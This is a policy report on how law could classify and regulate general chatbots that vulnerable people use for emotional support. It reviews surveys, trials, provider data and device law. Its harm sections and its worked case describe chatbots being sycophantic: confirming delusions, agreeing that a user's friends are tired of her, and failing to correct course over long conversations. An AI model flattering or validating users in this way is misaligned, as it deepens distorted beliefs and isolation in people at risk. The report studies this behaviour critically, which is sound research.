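# Choosing a regulatory class for general chatbots used by psychologically vulnerable people

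## What does it mean to put a general chatbot in a regulatory class?

A general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational AI assistant that a company offers for many purposes and does not market as treatment or therapy. People use these chatbots to draft letters, write code and look things up, and many also use them to talk about how they feel. Some of those people are psychologically vulnerable, meaning their mental state or circumstances make harm from a conversation more likely or more severe. Legislators did not have this use in mind when they wrote the main laws that might govern it, which cover medical devices, gambling, defective products and online safety.

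Putting a product in a regulatory class means deciding which body of law governs it. The class determines who supervises the product, what its provider must do and what happens if the provider breaks the rules. For most goods, the seller in effect chooses the class. A massage chair that a shop sells for relaxation is furniture, but the same chair may be a medical device if the shop sells it as a treatment for back pain. A product's intended purpose, or intended use in US law, is the use its manufacturer describes in labels, instructions and promotion.

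### The seller's purpose and the user's

That method works badly when users choose the purpose themselves. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) describes Claude as "not designed for emotional support and connection", but analyses 131,484 conversations in which people used it for emotional or psychological needs. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, which the user had not originally sought. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned people against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because what they tell it is not legally confidential.

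*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people commonly start getting emotional support from a chatbot while using it for another task, rather than by looking for a therapist. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a warm reply. The paper concludes that the law should define its scope by what a system does in practice, regardless of what its designers intended. However, a company controls its advertising far better than it controls what millions of people type, and a class defined by use could end up covering any software with a chat window.

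Users also tend to assume protections that do not exist. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for their mental health. Some believed that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covered these conversations as it covers sessions with a licensed therapist. The same paper shows that regulation can depend on how a company words its claims. Replika is a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or marketed for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Its maker can promise to "calm anxiety" and stay outside device regulation, as long as it does not claim to treat a diagnosable condition. US law calls low-risk products on the unregulated side of that line general wellness products.

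### How common the use is

In Britain, 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, according to *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, a November 2026 press release from the MHRA, the country's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The release doesn't cite a source for the figure, but the number and wording match Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over from autumn 2025. The figure was therefore probably a year old when the MHRA repeated it, and it counts occasional and regular users together. The poll also found that 66% of the users had gone to general chatbots and only 29% to products built for mental health, which may matter more for choosing a regulatory class.

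Surveys that ask narrower questions find fewer users. A survey for the charity Mind asked about the previous 12 months and found that one in five people were users, as the Patient Information Forum reported. Three in five of those users had turned to a chatbot instead of formal support such as talking therapy, according to Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026). Frequent use is even rarer. A British government body surveyed 2,028 people for the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, asking about companionship and social interaction as well as emotional support. A third had used AI in one of these ways, but only about 10% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), whose headline overstates what the survey measured.

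American figures are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half used no chatbot and one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share using them for emotional support was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. The best estimate for confiding in a chatbot, as opposed to looking up symptoms, seems to be about one in ten US adults.

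People in greater distress are more likely to turn to generative AI for mental health support. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought such help from it, as have almost half of those in severe psychological distress, Gawel reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026). The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) found a similar pattern, with a quarter of all respondents using AI this way, compared with more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. Only 9.1% of invited students took part, so the difference between these groups is more reliable than the overall share.

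Clinicians have noticed the change too. In a survey published by the British Psychological Society in October 2026, 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). The figure is poor evidence of a growth rate because it reflects a small group's impressions of their own clients, some of whom may just have become more willing to mention using AI.

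Providers' own data give much lower figures than the polls. Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, according to the study ITPro covered, and Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional in this sense. These figures are compatible with the polls because polls count people, while providers count messages or conversations. Someone who sends a hundred messages about spreadsheets and two about a divorce counts in a poll as a person who uses the chatbot for emotional support, but only about 2% of their messages are of that kind. A provider can therefore truthfully call emotional support a marginal use of its product even while a large minority of its customers rely on it for that.

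Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for support. Most were already in clinical care, although the health system has failed to reach some people who use chatbots this way. The most common reason respondents gave for turning to a chatbot was not wanting to burden other people. On this evidence, having more therapists would not end this use of chatbots.

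### Two senses of vulnerability

Lawmakers who want to protect vulnerable users can define vulnerability in two ways. They can treat it as a trait of a fixed group, identified by age, disability or diagnosis. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices largely takes this approach. If a practice is likely to affect a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, a court judges the practice from the standpoint of an average member of that group. Lawmakers can also treat vulnerability as a state that anyone can enter and leave. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, considers customers vulnerable if their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, and it lists bereavement, job loss and illness among those circumstances.

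In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman to treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences, though it varies with a person's relationships and situation. They criticise current chatbot rules for relying on narrower conceptions of it.

The choice of regulatory class determines what a provider has to know about its users, and when. A company can try to check once, at sign-up, whether someone belongs to a fixed group. This is feasible for age but much less attractive for diagnosis, because the provider would have to ask every customer for medical information and might then find it safest to turn away those who answered honestly. One in five adults in England has a common mental health condition, and only about half of them are getting treatment, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal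 harms* (2026). A rule that relied on treatment records would miss the other half, along with everyone going through a bad month without a diagnosis.

Temporary vulnerability shows only in what a person says and does, so a duty to respond to it is in practice a duty to monitor conversations, which brings false alarms and a loss of privacy. Knowing about a person's vulnerability also affects liability. English courts have long held that a defendant who knows of a particular person's weakness must take more care. In 1951, the House of Lords decided that an employer owed extra precautions to a mechanic it knew was blind in one eye. A user who types their psychiatric history into a chatbot has arguably told the provider, but it is much less clear whether a company knows what only its software has processed.

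### Four bodies of law

Medical device law grew out of injuries from products that no regulator had checked before sale. In the early 1970s a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, injured thousands of American women, and in 1976 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to demand evidence of safety before the riskiest devices are sold. The EU tightened its own rules in 2017, after a French company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The law is strict, but whether it applies depends on a product's intended purpose, so it mostly doesn't cover products whose makers promise no medical benefit.

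Gambling law applies to an activity, however the operator describes it. British governments long tolerated betting while trying not to stimulate demand. The Gambling Act 2005 allowed a more open market and made protecting children and other vulnerable people a licensing objective. Online accounts then gave operators a record of every stake, and the regulator came to expect them to use it. Licensees now have a harm-minimisation duty. They must look for markers of harm, which are signs in a customer's behaviour such as a sudden rise in spending, then intervene and check whether the intervention worked. No gambling statute covers chatbots, so a legislature would have to copy the model. It is attractive because chatbot providers can also see how each customer's behaviour changes over time.

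Product liability compensates people after an injury. In 1963, in a case about a home power tool, the Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer could be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and most other states followed. The European Community adopted a similar principle in 1985, when the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide were still a recent memory. An injured person can allege a design defect, meaning that the design made the product less safe than the law requires, or a failure to warn of a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. Judges developed these ideas in cases about machines and medicines, and they are harder to apply to a conversation.

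Online safety law is the newest of the four. From 2018, Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, argued that social media companies should owe their users a duty similar to the one that employers and occupiers of buildings owe to people on their premises. Public pressure grew after 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017. A coroner later found that material on social media had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services within its scope to assess and reduce certain risks to users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises them. Parliament drafted the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, so it is an awkward starting point for regulating chatbot conversations, which no other user sees.

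"Duty of care" has a different meaning in that Act than in the law of negligence. In negligence, it is a duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to someone else. The injured person enforces it by suing for compensation, and has to prove that the defendant owed the duty, broke it and so caused the damage. An online safety duty of care is statutory and concerns risks across a whole service. Ofcom can act on a poor risk assessment before anyone comes to harm. But a provider can comply fully while one user suffers badly, and even if the provider is fined, that user receives none of the money. Fraser and colleagues call for a general, open-ended duty of care on companion chatbot providers, and its effect would depend greatly on whether a regulator or injured users enforced it.

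### Five questions and one case

The same five questions, put to each body of law, show where they part ways.

1. What brings a product inside? It may be the maker's claims, the activity, the type of service or an injury.
2. Does the law act before harm or after it? Checks before sale can prevent an injury, but they fit poorly with software that changes every few weeks.
3. What must the provider do? The burden ranges from running a clinical study to adding a line of warning text.
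4. What must someone prove, and who has to prove it? A device maker may need to show that its product is safe. In a lawsuit the burden falls mostly on the injured person, and causation is likely to be the hardest part, since a mental health crisis seldom has a single cause.
5. Who can enforce? A power that belongs only to a regulator is worth as much as the regulator's budget and appetite. A private claim needs a claimant who is well enough to bring it, or a family willing to.

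Answers to these questions are easier to compare when applied to the same set of facts. The person in this worked case is invented.

A 34-year-old woman who has had three episodes of depression since her late teens subscribes to a general assistant for help with spreadsheets and client emails. The provider advertises it for work and study, and states in its terms of use that it is no substitute for professional care. In the third week, while drafting an email, she complains about her manager and gets a sympathetic reply. Within two months she is talking to the assistant most nights, often past midnight, and has told it about her diagnosis. The software keeps details from one session to the next.

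Some of the chatbot's output resembles treatment, such as breathing exercises and the kind of worksheet therapists use for testing negative thoughts. In much of the rest, it agrees with her, including that her friends seem tired of her. She stops answering their messages. The chatbot gives her a helpline number several times, but she does not call it, and each time the conversation continues. In the sixth month she reaches a crisis and goes into hospital, but she survives.

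She had already had three episodes, so nobody can say whether this one would have happened anyway. She also says the conversations helped on some of those nights.

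## How much harm and benefit comes from using general chatbots for emotional support?

Only the companies that run general chatbots can count how many of their users are in a similar state to the woman in the worked case. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI looked for three kinds of warning sign in ChatGPT conversations and gave two figures for each.

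| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns are easy to mix up. Fraser and colleagues, for example, write that 0.15% of interactions involve suicidal thoughts or intent, but 0.15% is the share of users. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

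ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is roughly 560,000. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added to get a total. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially, and that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused the signs. About one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users.

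OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new estimates. By then, the company had more than 900 million weekly users. The closest later figures come from its competitor Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076%, Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. These are shares of conversations, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's shares of users.

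### How a conversation could make things worse

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. It proposes a feedback loop that begins in training. Companies adjust their models partly using human ratings, and people tend to rate an answer more highly if it agrees with them, so the models learn to agree too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy.

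Suppose a user suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot gives a fluent, confident reply that treats the suspicion as reasonable, and he becomes surer of it and states it more strongly in his next message. Because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, its next reply builds on the stronger version. This can happen many times in a long conversation, and a memory feature can carry the result into the next session. A low mood could deepen in the same way. The woman in the worked case says that her friends seem tired of her, the chatbot agrees, and she stops answering the people who might have told her otherwise.

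There is decent evidence for the separate links in this chain. In a *Science* study summarised by Stanford (2026), people who got agreeable advice about personal conflicts became more convinced they were right and less empathetic, yet preferred the agreeable chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a potential for distortion, which is a concern if companies train on these ratings. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back. Anthropic says it halved the rate for relationship advice in its next model.

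Evidence for the whole loop is much thinner. Dohnány and colleagues tested it without human participants, by having one copy of a model play a paranoid user while another played the chatbot. Across 300 short conversations, each side's paranoia raised the other's. In the real conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, distortion mostly grew as the exchange went on, and most often the user was actively asking for confirmation. A chatbot that gives in to such requests may still do harm, though it is not the only source of the belief. Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional conversations found that users' tone typically became more positive as they talked, which the company took as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. This is somewhat reassuring about low mood but less so about delusions, because a person whose grand idea has just won approval will also sound happier.

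### Trials with general chatbots

Three large randomised trials have tested general-purpose models on ordinary adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, a joint OpenAI and MIT project that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The differences were small. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose freely, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

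Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This does not establish that heavier use caused these outcomes, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could both make someone lonelier and lengthen their conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the team's two preregistered questions, which concerned voice and topic rather than amount of use. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it cannot show whether four weeks with ChatGPT are better or worse than four weeks without it.

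In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of a chatbot's warmth more directly. They altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

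The same team looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who also talked about emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, but the result is perhaps the best evidence so far that a provider's design choices affect how attached people become.

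Talking about feelings did not help on average. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Giving the model access to earlier conversations did not affect health, which is some evidence against memory as a cause of harm, at least over four weeks in ordinary users.

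In the third trial, 2,302 British adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and about 75% of these later said they had followed its advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. But two to three weeks later, they felt no better than a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Nearly 60% of the control group also reported following the chatbot's advice, so part of the 75% may reflect how people answer such questions.

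The advice does not seem to have been bad. A filter blocked harmful replies during the trial, and without it only about 1% of participants would have seen one. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked answers from language models above the most popular human answers on the discussion site Reddit. Sensible advice may do little for average wellbeing in two or three weeks, and the same is probably true of most advice from friends.

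None of these trials studied people in crisis, and Luettgau and colleagues avoided doing so for ethical reasons. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about five minutes a day, far less than someone who talks to a chatbot past midnight most nights for months.

### Companion chatbots and purpose-built tools

Much of the other research covers products other than general chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The study was observational, and it surveyed 1,182 users at the start but only 439 at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for three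 weeks. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness.

The evidence of benefit is stronger for tools built for mental health. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, people who used the Flourish app over a semester reported better mood, a stronger sense of belonging and less loneliness. The researchers could not rule out that some of the effect came from feeling supported or from wanting to give the expected answers. In a 2025 trial where staff monitored the conversations, people who used Therabot, built at Dartmouth College to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders, did better than people on a waiting list. According to *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, evaluations of two older products, Woebot and Wysa, suggest some relief of depression and anxiety, but the field's evidence is still preliminary.

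A provider of a general chatbot can't use these results as evidence for its own product. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of benefit typically involve clinical supervision, special safeguards or a purpose-built tool, whereas most reports of serious harm come from people using general chatbots on their own. The Therabot trial and newspaper reports about ChatGPT therefore differ in the product used as well as in the outcome.

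### How chatbots reply to people in crisis

Safety tests avoid the ethical problem by examining the chatbot without involving users. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rates do not describe everyday conversations. It also wrote the standards, and the clinicians who graded a sample of replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts often disagree about what makes a good reply, a regulator will have trouble writing a precise rule.

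The length of a conversation greatly affects how well a chatbot responds. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time, and an older model, Opus 4.1, did so only 56% of the time. Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations in which earlier versions may have been sycophantic, and Opus 4.5 corrected course just 10% of the time. This test is deliberately harsh because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies presented as their own, but the same tendency applies when someone talks to a chatbot every night for months.

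*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also argues that risk usually builds up over days or weeks rather than at a single moment. A test of one reply would pass the chatbot in the worked case each time it gave the helpline number, but miss the months of agreement in between.

Outside tests show more mixed results. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, used test accounts posing as teenagers and found that Claude offered crisis resources and stayed on the subject when testers tried to change it. Diel and colleagues reviewed studies of many chatbots and concluded that replies to mental health queries often fall short of clinical standards. Many of those studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong now.

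### Patient records, case reports and lawsuits

To look for harm, psychiatrists in Denmark searched for mentions of chatbots in the notes of nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 (PsyPost). They found 181 notes that mentioned them (Futurism). For 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had bad consequences, most commonly involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders (Aarhus University's *New research*).

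Dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a rate of harm. The true number could be much higher, because staff do not routinely ask about chatbots. But a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT does not show that ChatGPT made them worse, since delusions have long included whatever technology was current. Mentions of harm rose over the period, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the psychiatrists, attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*.

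Single case reports give more detail about how harm might happen. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot had confirmed their delusions. The patient's doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Such reports can suggest a mechanism, but the literature review in *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that they cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Doctors tend to write up striking cases, so a case in which a chatbot talked a patient out of a delusion is less likely to be published.

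Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns have a similar limit, because claimants choose which cases to bring and their complaints contain allegations that no court has yet tested. But lawsuits can uncover whole conversations and internal company documents that researchers never see. Fraser and colleagues call the reported deaths sentinel events, meaning cases grave enough to reveal a plausible path to harm, though they don't prove that chatbots cause such deaths in general. They add that coroners and clinics rarely record whether a person used a chatbot.

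### Why cause is so hard to show

Because distress itself leads people to chatbots, users will look worse than non-users even if chatbots do no harm. A randomised trial solves that problem but is far too small to measure effects on rare events. Suppose a certain kind of crisis happens to one person in 10,000 each month, and a chatbot doubles the risk. In a month-long trial with 1,000 people in each group, there would most likely be no cases in either. Among 800 million users, the same doubling would mean 80,000 extra crises a month. The null results for average wellbeing therefore don't rule out serious harm or great benefit to a small minority.

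Chatbot providers could come closest to measuring these harms and benefits, because they can release a change to a random share of their users and compare millions of accounts. But they would see only what people type, so they wouldn't know who was admitted to hospital.

The right comparison also depends on what a person would have done without the chatbot. Anthropic found that some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned any other source of support, although some of the rest may have had one without mentioning it. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society. People in that research described turning to general chatbots when they were alone and finding relief in them. They generally knew they were not talking to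 a human.

For someone who is waiting for treatment or has given up on it, the alternative to a mediocre conversation with a chatbot at two in the morning may be no conversation. None of the trials compared a general chatbot with nothing among such people. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom its users would have asked instead. This gap matters for every kind of regulation, because nobody has measured the harm done by a rule that makes providers end such conversations.

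### What regulators and courts would still need to know

A medical device regulator would want to weigh benefit against risk in a defined group of patients using a defined version of the product. But the large trials recruited from the general public, and companies replace their models within months.

Duties modelled on gambling law require markers of harm that appear early enough to act on. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more common where users were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot, reliant on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. These may be useful markers, but the researchers examined single conversations and did not learn what happened to the users afterwards. It is also unclear which interventions work. OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks and Anthropic shows a banner with helplines, but in their posts neither company says whether users then took breaks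 or called a helpline.

A court in a product liability case has to decide whether a design harmed one particular person, and even a good population study would be limited evidence of that. If a design doubled the risk of a crisis, half of the crises among its users would have happened anyway, and the study could not show whether the crisis of the woman in the worked case was one of them. Kirk and colleagues showed that a less warm design reduces attachment, but not that it prevents injury.

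An online safety regulator needs figures it can compare across companies and over time. OpenAI counts users per week, Anthropic counts conversations, and each uses its own definitions. OpenAI has said its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones.

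## When does a general chatbot count as a medical device?

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. The harm it could do mostly matters later, when a regulator decides how strictly to control it. A general chatbot that its provider sells for work and study therefore starts outside device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, even if many people talk to it about their depression. Whether it can still come under device law depends on what the law accepts as evidence of purpose, and American law accepts a wider range of evidence than European law does.

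### The American test

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device in two main ways. Its maker may intend it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Or the maker may intend it to affect the structure or a function of the body by means other than chemical action or metabolism, a condition that separates devices from drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this definition to software and to psychiatric conditions. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) includes even products meant to increase a patient's access to mental health professionals under this definition.

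The next step is to check the exclusions that Congress added in 2016. One covers software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function is unrelated to any disease or condition. A chatbot that suggests a walk after a stressful day clearly qualifies, unless its maker promotes the walks as a treatment for depression.

Another exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasoning. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets this exclusion more broadly than before, for example where software gives a doctor a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. A chatbot that advises patients still doesn't qualify, because the statute reserves the exclusion for software used by professionals. Even when no exclusion applies, a product is a device only if it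 meets the definition of one.

The FDA also revised its general wellness guidance in January 2026. The guidance covers only low-risk products intended solely for general wellness. Makers of these products can claim to calm or relax people, and can mention a disease in limited terms, for instance by claiming that tracking sleep and exercise may help someone live well with anxiety. The 2026 changes mainly concerned wearable sensors, so they did little to clarify the status of chatbots. The guidance illustrates risk with examples such as implants and lasers, which are little help in judging a chatbot whose main danger may be that it agrees with a depressed user for months.

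The FDA has chosen not to enforce its medical device rules against low-risk software functions, even when the software meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is an app that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" for coping when their anxiety rises.

### What a company knows about its users

All of these steps depend on intended use, which an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines as the objective intent of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it, as well as from what they say.

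Under the same regulation, the FDA can also consider whether a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise. Under a limit added in 2021, a firm does not intend a new use merely because it knows that health care providers are using its device that way. This protects, for example, the maker of an approved heart device that surgeons have started using in a different operation. The limit applies only to use by health care providers, and only to devices that have already been through the FDA's system or that the FDA has exempted from review, so on its wording it does not protect the provider of an unreviewed chatbot that people use on their own. Knowledge would also be easy to prove, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on emotional use.

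However, courts have been reluctant to infer intent from a maker's knowledge of how people use its product. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), campaigners argued that cigarettes were drugs because smokers used them for the effects of nicotine. A federal appeals court upheld the FDA's refusal to regulate cigarettes. It reasoned that, without any claims by the maker, consumers' behaviour could establish intent only if they used the product almost exclusively for the medical purpose. A general chatbot would fall far short of that standard, because providers class only a small share of their traffic as emotional.

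The FDA tried again in 1996, relying partly on tobacco companies' internal documents about nicotine. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco, and it did not decide how to prove intended use. So a company's knowledge can probably strengthen a case built on other evidence, but is unlikely to be enough by itself.

### The European test

Under Article 2(1) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Article 2(12) defines that intention by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional and sales materials or statements, and in its clinical evaluation. It does not mention design, distribution or what the manufacturer knows about its customers. The Regulation's preamble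 adds that general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. This is the clearest support for a general chatbot's provider in any of the three systems.

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on how much a product's function matters in deciding whether it is a medical device, both times under an older directive with a similar definition. In *Brain Products* (2012), BioSemi sold a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity and said that it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that the system needed certification as a medical device anyway. The Court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so it was not enough that a doctor could use BioSemi's system for diagnosis.

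*Snitem* (2017) looks more favourable to a test based on function, but it does not show that a product's function can override its maker's denial of a medical purpose. Philips sold hospital software that used a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that this function was a medical device even though the software never acted on anyone's body. It also held that when a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need certification. Philips itself maintained that its software was a device, because that status would free it from a separate French certification requirement, so the Court did not have to consider a maker's denial.

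National regulators apply these rulings through a guidance document called MDCG 2019-11, which they revised in June 2025. To count as a medical device under the guidance, software must do more with data than store it, transmit it or run a simple search, and it must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A chatbot that replies to one person's account of their symptoms arguably meets both conditions. The manufacturer must also present the software as having a medical purpose, which makers of general chatbots normally don't do. The guidance states expressly that the risk of harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device.

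### The British test

British law derives from the older EU rules, and a product's purpose is determined from much the same sources. Under the MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, a product's status depends on whether it has a medical purpose and whether it does more than a digital leaflet would. A general chatbot clearly does more, so its status depends on its purpose.

In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on how to judge the intended purpose of products built on language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the views of the regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives who took part, and is not MHRA policy. They thought that verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "alleviate", and nouns such as "disorder", tend to imply a medical purpose, although no single word is decisive. They also thought that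 the same advice could be medical in one context but not another. A recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but it might be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

This is a problem for the provider of a general chatbot, because the chatbot advises both kinds of people and the provider often doesn't know which kind is using it. The delegates' distinction between "You may have this disease" and "You have this disease" seems weaker. They were less inclined to see the first as medical advice, but a frightened user could easily read both as a diagnosis, and a language model may produce either wording in answer to much the same question. The MHRA accepts that, where the user is a lay person, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as "direct diagnosis", a concept it uses to set a device's risk class.

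### What could move a general chatbot across the line

Advertising is the clearest case. A provider that advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression has given it a medical purpose in all three systems, and app store text counts as much as a television commercial. Executives' statements can also count, because the American regulation covers oral statements by a company's representatives and Article 2(12) includes promotional statements. Product names matter too, and the workshop's delegates advised makers of non-clinical tools to avoid names such as "Clinical Companion".

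A health mode is harder to classify. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI said it was designed to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The feature was not available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK at launch, which could be because of either device law or data protection law. Building a separate area for health questions is a design choice, so in the United States it is evidence of intended use. It also weakens the argument that the product is general-purpose, at least for that part of it.

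The workshop considered a comparable feature planned by Numan, a digital healthcare company that offers an AI health coach as a wellness tool. The coach would explain users' blood test results. The MHRA's report places the boundary roughly where such a coach uses a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or claims to do so. A health mode that explains a cholesterol result in plain language could stay unregulated, but this would be harder if it also recommended a change of medication.

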